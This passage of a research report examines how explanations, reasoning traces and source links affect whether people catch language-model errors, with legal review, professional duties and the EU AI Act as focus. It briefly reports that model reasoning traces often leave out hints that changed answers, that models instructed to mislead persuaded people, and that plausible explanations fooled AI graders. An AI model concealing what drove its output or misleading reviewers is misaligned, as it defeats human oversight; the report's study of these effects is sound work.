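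Both explanations and sources made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. For sources, this could be a problem in legal work, where a link may open a real case that doesn't support the statement. Kim and colleagues recommend sources that are accurate and relevant, and cite an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on source links. In the Australian study, one click on an information button brought up the passage itself, which avoided part of this problem.

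### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is usually much longer than an explanation and can contain false starts. Fernandes and colleagues tested whether it helps people solve logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In one of their examples, participants had to find the statement most similar to Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. (The intended answer is presumably that good people may not have good sense.)

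In a preregistered experiment, 559 people solved ten such problems with a chatbot. One group saw only its answers, another saw the full trace before the answer, and a third saw a summary of the trace with the answer. Participants then estimated how many problems they had solved correctly.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
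| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

The summary did not improve performance, and people with the full trace did significantly worse than both other groups, yet they gave about the same estimates of their own performance. In all three groups, these estimates barely correlated with actual performance (about 0.1).

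The researchers chose problems that the models got right exactly half the time, so a participant who copied every answer would have scored 5. All three groups scored higher, but the total scores don't show whether the full trace made people accept more wrong answers or reject more right ones.

It's also unclear whether the trace itself lowered the scores. GPT-5, which the other two groups used, doesn't reveal its full trace, so the full-trace group used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. That model got the same number of problems right, but its explanations may have been harder to follow. Participants in this group also saw the final answer only if they pressed a button, so anyone who gave up on a long trace and guessed would have missed the model's correct answers. The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is easier to interpret because both groups used GPT-5, and their scores were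 practically equal.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports results for right and wrong answers separately. The researchers gave high-school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants usually couldn't solve the problems themselves, so they had to judge each answer largely from the material shown with it. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

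Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer, two saw either the trace or a summary of it, and two saw arguments that another model wrote afterwards. These arguments either defended the answer or gave points for and against it.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
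| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct, and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their table doesn't fully support this. The one-sided argument did make people accept more of both. But the full trace improved their judgement, because they accepted many more right answers and practically the same share of wrong ones. Overall accuracy was the same with the trace as with the two-sided arguments, at 60.4%.

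They also calculate what they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

The figure is 54 / (75 + 54) = 41.9% with the full trace and 47.3% with the answer alone, the highest of the five groups. By this measure, every kind of explanation helped somewhat, although the paper's introduction says that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust.

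All these differences are uncertain. Each percentage is based on roughly 100 judgements, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points, even if the judgements are independent. Reviewers accepted wrong answers about 7 points less often with the two-sided arguments than with the answer alone, which could easily be chance. The trace's effect on right answers is about twice the standard error and is the clearest change from the answer-only group in the table.

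Two-sided arguments are still worth trying in legal tools. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research on fact-checking in which making a case for and against a claim seemed to reduce overreliance, though not eliminate it. For the lease, a two-sided note might say that clause 14 governs notice and that 60 days is common, but that the clause states 30 days. The reviewer needs that last fact, but a model that had misread the clause might leave it out and offer a weak objection instead.

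### Flawed reasons and persuasive ones

A model may also give a reviewer a right answer with a bad reason. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people a model's answers to factual questions, with step-by-step reasons that were either correct or contained a planted flaw. When asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast, for example, the model answered no. The flawed version of its reasoning began by placing Miami in California but still reached that answer.

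People accepted 94% of the answers with correct reasons and 86% of those with flawed ones. They seem to have noticed some flaws, but most made no difference to the decision. In the Miami example, accepting the answer was right because the answer was true. The experiment therefore shows that people often overlook or forgive bad reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about whether they accept false answers. It also can't show whether people would have done better without the reasons, because all participants had access to them.

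Sun and colleagues also added one sentence to some of the explanations, expressing either certainty or uncertainty about the model's reasoning. People accepted 96% of the answers when the sentence expressed certainty and 84% when it expressed uncertainty. The sentence changed the acceptance rate more than the flaws did, although it contained no evidence about the question.

A reviewer using a legal tool could be persuaded more by the statement "I am confident in this interpretation of clause 14" than by a sound interpretation. The statement would be useful only if the model's stated confidence matched how often it was right.

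*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more persuasive explanations do more harm, in a study of 320 people. Participants saw a table of facts about a person and predicted whether that person earned more than a certain income or would pass a school course. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Its predictions were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the style.

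None of the explanations significantly changed how often people were right. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. The persuasive style produced a similar increase that fell just short of significance. The extreme style slowed people's decisions and seems to have put them off, since they followed the prediction less often than with the neutral style.

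Participants also learned after each of 20 decisions whether they had been right, but explanations still didn't help them overall. A lawyer who approves an incorrect notice period may not discover the mistake for months, if at all.

### Why people accept wrong answers with explanations

Fluency is one possible cause, since people may take a clear, well-written explanation as a sign that the answer is right or that they have understood the problem themselves. Fernandes and colleagues found that how pleasant and interesting participants rated the chatbot statistically helped explain how much they overestimated their scores, while trust did not. This fits the idea, but participants rated the chatbot after finishing the task, so those who thought they had done well may have given it better ratings for that reason.

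Palod and colleagues offer more direct evidence that a trace people find helpful makes them more likely to accept an answer without improving their judgement. When participants found a trace helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct.

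But fluency can't explain everything, because then the extremely persuasive explanations would have had the largest effect. Explanations also seem to need some content to be persuasive. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested this on 14 AI models that graded other models' answers. Plausible explanations made the graders reject fewer wrong answers, and also lowered the share of right answers they rejected by about 11 percentage points. Text that looked like an explanation but contained nothing specific had a slight opposite effect.

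People may react differently from models. Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier research in which even content-free justifications could affect people's trust. The result with AI judges is still useful for source-linking tools that use a second model to check whether a passage supports a claim. A cautious developer would give that model the claim and the passage but not the first model's explanation.

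Another possible cause is that reading an explanation closely takes effort, and looking up the facts behind it takes more. Participants quoted in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long traces overwhelming and turned to web searches or their own knowledge to check them. In the Australian study, the explanations raised acceptance most for lists and summaries, which take the most work to check.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found by accident that people may pay little attention to an AI system's explanations. Their participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI system's suggestion, usually with an explanation of which facts had influenced it, and then made a final choice. As an attention check, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the incorrect option inside one explanation. Of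 the participants who were shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction.

This doesn't mean that 87% of people ignore explanations. Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid the instruction too well, and it appeared in the easiest task, where the system agreed with the choice every participant had already made. A person who has just reached the same conclusion has little reason to read further. Across all the tasks, people took about four times as long over the final decision with a written explanation as without one, so many were reading something. But they took only a little over half as long when the system agreed with them as when it disagreed.

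A lawyer who has seen many leases with 60-day notice periods may expect the same period in the next one. If the model wrongly writes "60 days", the lawyer is likely to agree and spend less time on the explanation. Errors are therefore most likely to survive when the model's output matches the lawyer's own mistaken assumption.

However, the effort of checking can't fully explain the Australian results. The retrieved passages also made checking quicker, and people who used them rejected about twice as many wrong answers as people who read explanations.

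A source passage gives the reader evidence that doesn't depend on the model, while an explanation may only restate the model's conclusion at greater length. In the lease example, the passage from clause 14 contains the words "30 days", so anyone who reads it can see the mistake. The explanation "clause 14 sets the notice period, which is 60 days" looks relevant but contains nothing that would expose it.

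Most of the other results fit this account. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, but explanations without contradictions did not. A contradiction is evidence that something is wrong, so it should help even a reader who knows nothing about the subject. In the experiment on persuasion, GPT-4o wrote its explanations from facts that participants could already see in the table, so the explanations gave them no new evidence.

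Irons and colleagues suggest a related cause from general research on automation. Software that finds information tends to help people, whereas software that recommends a decision tends to make them less alert to its errors. In their experiment, the passages only provided information, while the explanations also recommended an answer. Both causes would produce the same result, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. A tool that quoted clause 14 word for word and added "therefore 60 days" could separate them. Reviewers should catch the error if the main problem is the lack of evidence, but many would still approve it if the main problem is the recommendation.

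### Evidence that explanations can help

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from the test with exam problems, although its authors drew the opposite conclusion. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones. When participants said they didn't know how to solve a problem, they judged 59% of the answers correctly with the trace and 47% without it. A long trace with repeated expressions of doubt or changes of direction may show readers that the model had difficulty with the problem, which a polished summary would conceal.

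This result comes from groups of 25 people, and the larger experiment with LSAT-style problems found no such benefit. But participants in the larger experiment had to solve each problem themselves, while the exam participants only had to say whether the model's answer was right, which is closer to a reviewer's job. The diagram experiment, which asked students to find mistakes in maths solutions, also suggests that people can use written reasoning well when they can check each step from the information in front of them.

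People can also learn to be more careful. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were very effective at persuading people of answers to scientific questions, including false ones. A poor record made a model less persuasive when outside feedback showed participants whether its earlier advice had been right. But their adjustment was far from perfect, and people who recognised that a model was unreliable couldn't tell whether it was making errors or had been told to mislead them.

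Reviewers can learn that a model is often wrong without learning to tell which of its answers are wrong. A lawyer who has caught several of a tool's errors might reasonably trust all its answers less. That would help the lawyer catch the next wrong notice period, but it would also mean rechecking more correct ones. Participants in the experiment on persuasion got feedback after every decision, and explanations still did not improve their accuracy, perhaps because they learned how reliable the model was but not how to spot a bad explanation.

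Improvements over people's unaided judgement are limited evidence that explanations help. In the study of student drop-outs, participants were right 65.5% of the time before they saw the system's suggestion and 72.3% afterwards, but some of them had no explanation. The system was right on 11 of 15 tasks (73%), so participants could have improved as much by following it more often, without learning anything from its explanations.

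### How far the results apply to lawyers

Lawyers have more reason to be careful than people recruited online. A lawyer's mistake can harm a client and lead to a complaint, while most of these participants risked a few dollars at most. Irons and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had no stake in the data beyond the task, and that professionals who know how their source documents are organised might be less likely to accept a model's explanation.

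Knowing the subject probably helps too. Without any explanation, participants in the exam experiment who said they knew the answer to a problem judged 80% of the model's answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who thought they might solve it with more time. In that middle group, accuracy was 52% with a summary of the trace and 64% with two-sided arguments. These subgroups are small, but a lawyer working slightly outside their own field is probably in a similar position, knowing enough to follow an explanation but not enough to see what's wrong with it.

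General legal aptitude may help reviewers catch errors less than knowledge of the particular question does. Among the participants who solved LSAT-style problems, the 39 who had taken the real test solved 5.56 on average, while the others solved 5.95. That group was small, and people who have taken an admission test aren't necessarily lawyers. But the legal workers who checked non-disclosure agreements in the highlighting study had relevant degrees and jobs, and they still scored below the model they were checking.

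According to *From archive to resource* (2026), curators at the drug companies Bayer and Roche checked data that a language model had extracted from old research reports. For each item, the software quoted the text on which the model had based its answer and gave the page number. This saved the curators searching and helped them tell whether the model had relied on a section that didn't contain the information or had drawn the wrong conclusion from the right section. For the lease, a quotation of clause 9 would reveal the first mistake, and a quotation of "30 days" beside the answer "60 days" would reveal the second.

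This suggests that professionals also benefit from seeing the passage itself, though it describes a process the curators used to improve the software and doesn't report how many errors they missed. *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026) studied academic researchers, who are used to checking sources. They still had trouble verifying a model's output when they couldn't tell which sources it had used, or when it misrepresented those sources.

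The experiments also had higher error rates than a lawyer might see in routine review. Wrong answers made up 30% of the total in the Australian study and half in the experiments with LSAT-style and exam problems. In the LSAT-style experiment, the researchers deliberately included problems that the models got wrong. The models would do better on an ordinary test, and *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* describes a model that answered every question on an official LSAT correctly. A lawyer who finds one unsupported claim in 50 has much less reason to stay alert than a participant who sees a wrong answer every third time. Lawyers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors in routine review than participants did in these experiments, even if lawyers are more careful.

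Checking an answer against a passage is also harder in law. In the Australian study, an answer was correct if it agreed with the article. A lawyer who has the right three paragraphs of a lease still has to know whether an amendment or a statute overrides them.

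## What do lawyers and legal rules require of these displays?

Lawyers in two interview studies wanted displays that keep the original wording in view and lead quickly to other texts that could change its meaning. Many were wary of tools that replace their own judgment about what deserves attention. Professional rules require lawyers to verify what they file, and from December 2027 European Union law will require certain AI systems to help people interpret and override their output. None of these rules prescribes a source link, a heat map or any other particular display.

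### Keeping every word in view

In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) showed three prototypes to 22 legal professionals with an average of 16.5 years in the profession. Fifteen said they often or very often skimmed long documents, and four warned that skimming can lead to serious mistakes.

One prototype fades less important words to grey. It shortens each sentence in stages, keeping it grammatical throughout, and shades words according to the level of detail they add. Suppose clause 14 of a lease reads, "The tenant must give at least 30 days' notice in writing before moving out." The software might leave "The tenant must give 30 days' notice" in black and fade the rest. A tenant who read only the black words could give invalid notice by text message. The result looks like a heat map, but the shading shows which words the software treated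 as dispensable, not which words influenced a model's output.

Ten participants preferred this display to an AI-written summary, four preferred the summary, and eight expressed no preference. Those who liked the grey text valued being able to check the faded words without opening another document. One said the big problem with AI summaries was not knowing what they had left out. But one participant wanted a summary to interpret difficult material, and another kept trying to read the grey words, which made reading harder.

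Participants mainly objected that small words can have large legal effects, citing "at least" and the difference between "must" and "may". One called the display "totally useless" because a lawyer has to read every word. Some advised against using it for contracts, statutes and litigation documents, the texts a reviewer most often has to check.

Even its supporters disagreed about when to use it. One said it spared them the first reading, while another would use it only to refresh their memory after a first reading. The second approach is safer because the reader already knows what the grey words say, but it saves time only on later readings.

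Another prototype lines up similar sentences from many documents. Participants thought it could help them compare contract clauses and spot unusual ones, such as a 60-day notice period in a landlord's otherwise identical leases. The third shows writers up to fifty similar sentences from earlier documents. It blocks copying and pasting to discourage plagiarism in academic work. Two participants found this block a poor fit for legal drafting because lawyers routinely adapt old wording.

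Participants also asked for features more like the source links in current legal tools. One wanted every answer linked to its exact source reference. Others wanted to see where suggested wording came from, what the collection behind a tool contained, or which sources were more authoritative. If a tool lists clause 14 and a landlord's leaflet as equal sources for "30 days", the lawyer has to judge which is more authoritative without the tool's help.

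These findings are participants' opinions, based mostly on demonstrations. The prototypes displayed research papers on human-computer interaction, not legal texts. The first participant tried them directly, but the searches returned nothing legally meaningful, so the researchers demonstrated the prototypes to everyone else and discussed them. Each of the three researchers had helped build at least one prototype, which may have made participants more polite, although the researchers worded their questions to reduce this effect. Nobody measured whether the grey text made people miss an exception. In the experiment on reasoning formats, people's preferences predicted their accuracy poorly, so a ten-to-four preference doesn't establish that grey text is safer than a summary.

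### Following a rule into other texts

Unlike checking a fact against a document, checking a statement of law often doesn't end when the reviewer finds the right passage, because other texts can alter what that passage means. *LEXPLORER* (Fürst, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes three reasons for this. Legal texts change in different ways, since legislatures amend statutes in place while courts add new decisions. References between texts can be as precise as a single subparagraph. Some texts also have the authority to settle what others mean. For example, a ruling by the European Court of Justice can change what counts as "personal data" under the GDPR without changing the regulation's wording.

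The invented lease can have the same problem. Suppose a housing statute lets tenants leave on 14 days' notice if their home becomes unsafe, and an appeal court later decides that severe damp makes a home unsafe. The statement "The tenant must give 30 days' notice" would match clause 14 but be wrong for a tenant whose home has severe damp. The reviewer would also have to know whether the decision applies where the tenant lives, and whether the statute was in force on the day the tenant gave notice.

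A source link from "30 days" to clause 14 wouldn't lead the reviewer to the statute or the later decision, because the lease may not cite the statute and the statute was written before the decision. The reviewer needs links from a provision to the later texts that cite or interpret it.

Lexplorer, a prototype by Fürst and colleagues, provides such links for about 200,000 EU legal documents. They designed it after interviewing 15 people with experience of EU law, ten of them academics. The interviewees said they switched between PDFs, browser tabs and text searches, and they doubted that legal databases were complete. In Lexplorer, marks beside a paragraph show which other documents refer to it. A side-by-side view highlights changes between versions of a law, and circular diagrams draw lines between connected provisions.

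Lexplorer doesn't display a language model's output, so it can help a reviewer investigate the sources of a statement but not how a model produced it.

Twenty people then tried the prototype, including five who had taken part in the interviews. Their three tasks were to explore how court decisions had developed the definition of personal data, identify important changes to the European Climate Law, and explore the documents that make up the Common European Asylum System.

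At least ten participants welcomed the reference features, and at least ten liked the side-by-side views. Between five and nine found the diagrams useful, while others had trouble reading them or saw little point in them. Between five and nine felt overwhelmed by the number of functions, though some expected this to pass with practice. Of the 19 who rated the interface, 14 agreed that it was intuitive and responsive, but many also said the tasks had required more than a little mental effort.

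Fürst and colleagues originally planned to have people find a fixed number of legal provisions with both Lexplorer and EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database. The legal scholar who tested this plan hardly touched the prototype and kept asking how the task was relevant to their work. The researchers switched to open-ended tasks, didn't measure accuracy or time, and concluded that evaluators should "resist quantification" in fields like law.

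The scholar's reaction is a good reason to reject that task, but the general conclusion is too strong. A researcher could give lawyers a memo that overlooks an amendment, let them check it in their usual way, and count how many notice the omission. Reviewers might also need fewer functions than Lexplorer offers. Its participants were mostly academics exploring a broad question, whereas a reviewer has to accept or reject a particular statement.

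### Are checkable reasons enough?

One view is that a legal statement should be judged by the reasons for it, whatever process produced them. An appeal court normally reviews the reasons a judge gave and doesn't try to reconstruct how the judge reached them. Likewise, a lawyer who has read clause 14, the statute and the relevant decisions can properly approve "30 days", even if the model wrote it because the period is common in its training data. The lawyer has adopted the reasons and can defend them to a client or a judge. This view is also practical because reviewers can check the sources themselves, while methods for tracing the cause inside a model remain incomplete and mostly unavailable to them.

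The opposing view is that sound reasons can conceal an improper cause. Courts already look behind stated reasons in some situations. They can set aside even a well-reasoned judgment if the judge had a financial interest in the outcome. An employer who gives a lawful reason for dismissing a worker can still lose if the real reason was the worker's race.

Supporters of a right to explanation also argue that people need explanations to contest decisions. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a European consumer organisation, argues that people can't challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions without knowing the reasons for them. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), on the Austrian social ministry's website, says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

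The explanation a person needs depends on their complaint. A tenant who lost a deposit because someone misread the notice period may need only the stated reasons, since those would reveal the mistake. A tenant who suspects discrimination needs evidence of what affected the outcome.

The causal question becomes more important when the law allows several answers. Clause 14 gives one notice period, but if a court has to decide how much to reduce a tenant's rent after a flood, 20% and 30% might both be defensible. Suppose a model recommends 30% for tenants with common local surnames and 20% for otherwise identical tenants with foreign ones. Each recommendation could link accurately to the lease and relevant decisions, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time might find nothing wrong.

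The court could test for this by changing only the surname and rerunning each case, many times if the model's answers vary. If the recommended reduction consistently moved from 30% to 20%, the surname affected the output. This is the same kind of test as deleting clause 14 from the lease. A heat map that shaded the surname would be a reason to run the test, but couldn't replace it. A reasoning trace that never mentioned the surname couldn't replace the test either, since models often leave out hints that changed their answers.

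For an ordinary memo on the terms of a lease, the first view is stronger because the lawyer can settle the question from the sources. It is weaker when a court or public authority chooses between several defensible outcomes for a person. Each of those decisions needs sound reasons, and someone also has to test what influences the system across many decisions.

### The lawyer's duty to verify

In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, applies lawyers' ethical duties to generative AI. The opinion is advisory and lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task.

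An article in the National Law Review criticises the opinion for suggesting that previous experience with a tool may justify less independent verification. A lawyer who checked a familiar research tool's output less carefully could file invented citations. The article points out that vendors update models and redesign interfaces, so last week's results may not predict today's. The opinion also describes generative AI as "a rapidly moving target", which is hard to reconcile with relying on past experience.

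This criticism is persuasive for legal citations. The harm a false citation can do usually outweighs the time it takes to open the cited case and read the relevant passage. Experience is also a biased measure of reliability, because lawyers remember the errors they caught and never hear about most of the ones they missed. Someone who rarely opens the links could use a tool for a year and believe it had made no mistakes.

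Lighter checking makes more sense when a lawyer can measure the error rate and individual mistakes do little harm. For instance, a firm that uses a model to sort 5,000 old contracts by type could check a random 200 by hand and repeat the check after every update to the tool.

Opinion 512 doesn't prescribe a display, and a vendor's label saying "verified" doesn't transfer the lawyer's responsibility to the vendor.

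In the English case Cork v Smith, Pinsent Masons gave a judge a false quotation from a real insolvency rule. A display that linked to the official rule and showed it beside the quotation would have let the firm compare them in seconds. Software that required an exact match, as ContraVis does for its evidence, should have rejected the quotation before anyone sent it to the court.

An ordinary link to the rule would have helped only if someone at the firm had opened it and read the text. Even then, they couldn't have learned from it what power the court had to release the liquidator, which was the judge's question. The firm might have had to search other provisions and earlier decisions to find such a power or establish that none existed.

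A tool that had to attach a working link to every citation could have stopped the lawyer from citing any non-existent cases in the Sullivan & Cromwell bankruptcy motion.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's most detailed requirements for interpreting output apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. One high-risk category covers systems intended to help judicial authorities research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts, as well as systems intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution. A law firm's tool for checking a client's lease would normally fall outside this category, so the firm's lawyers would have to rely on their professional duties for guidance instead.

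The requirements don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, shows that legislators postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the new date covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 13 and 14 on transparency and human oversight.

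The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in another chapter but depends on the same classification. According to a Council of the EU working paper on the proposed delay, Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, would not apply until the first of those sections did. Article 86 would therefore cover no high-risk systems before then. FPF also lists a separate provision for systems intended for public authorities, so a tool that a court already uses may have a different deadline.

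The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have it developed, from deployers, such as a court that uses it. The table shows what the three articles would mean for a display in a court.

| Provision | What it requires | What a display could contribute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Enough transparency for the deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately | Source passages, with a clear account of what the links do and don't show | Which kind of attribution the system must offer |
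| Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively, interpret its output and override it | Evidence beside each statement, and an easy way to reject or correct it | What share of errors a reviewer must be able to catch |
| Article 86 | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | A record of what the model suggested and what the court changed | Whether the explanation must identify what caused the model's output |

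Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text (2026), also requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limitations. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. This wording appears not to require a dedicated explanation feature in every system, although the general duty of transparency still applies. The accuracy figures cover only the system's performance, so a provider could report that 95% of a tool's statements are correct without testing whether judges notice the 5% that are wrong.

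Article 14, also in the European Commission's text, requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. These aims can conflict. A fluent explanation beside "60 days" would look like an interpretation tool, but in the Australian experiment people who read explanations instead of sources caught about half as many errors.

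Awareness may also be too weak a remedy. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They also identify difficulties in enforcing a duty to enable awareness. For example, a provider could add a notice telling court staff to check every source, but this would do little for a clerk who has 80 statements to check in an hour or who must open four screens to reach each source.

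Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide the explanation, so a tenant affected by a court's decision would ask the court rather than the company that built the model. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and national or EU law can make exceptions.

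Suppose a model drafts a finding that the tenant owed 60 days' notice, and the judge adopts it. An explanation of the system's role would have to disclose that the model drafted the finding. The main elements of the decision would include the notice period and the clause the judge relied on. A source link to clause 14 would help the tenant show that the period was wrong.

A tenant who suspected bias would want to know more, such as whether the model would have written 30 days for someone with a different surname. The phrase "role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" could cover only how the court used the draft, which a log could show, or it could also cover what the system's output depended on. BEUC argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively, which favours the broader reading in a case of suspected discrimination. Even on that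 reading, the court would do better to test changed versions of the case than to give the tenant the model's reasoning trace.
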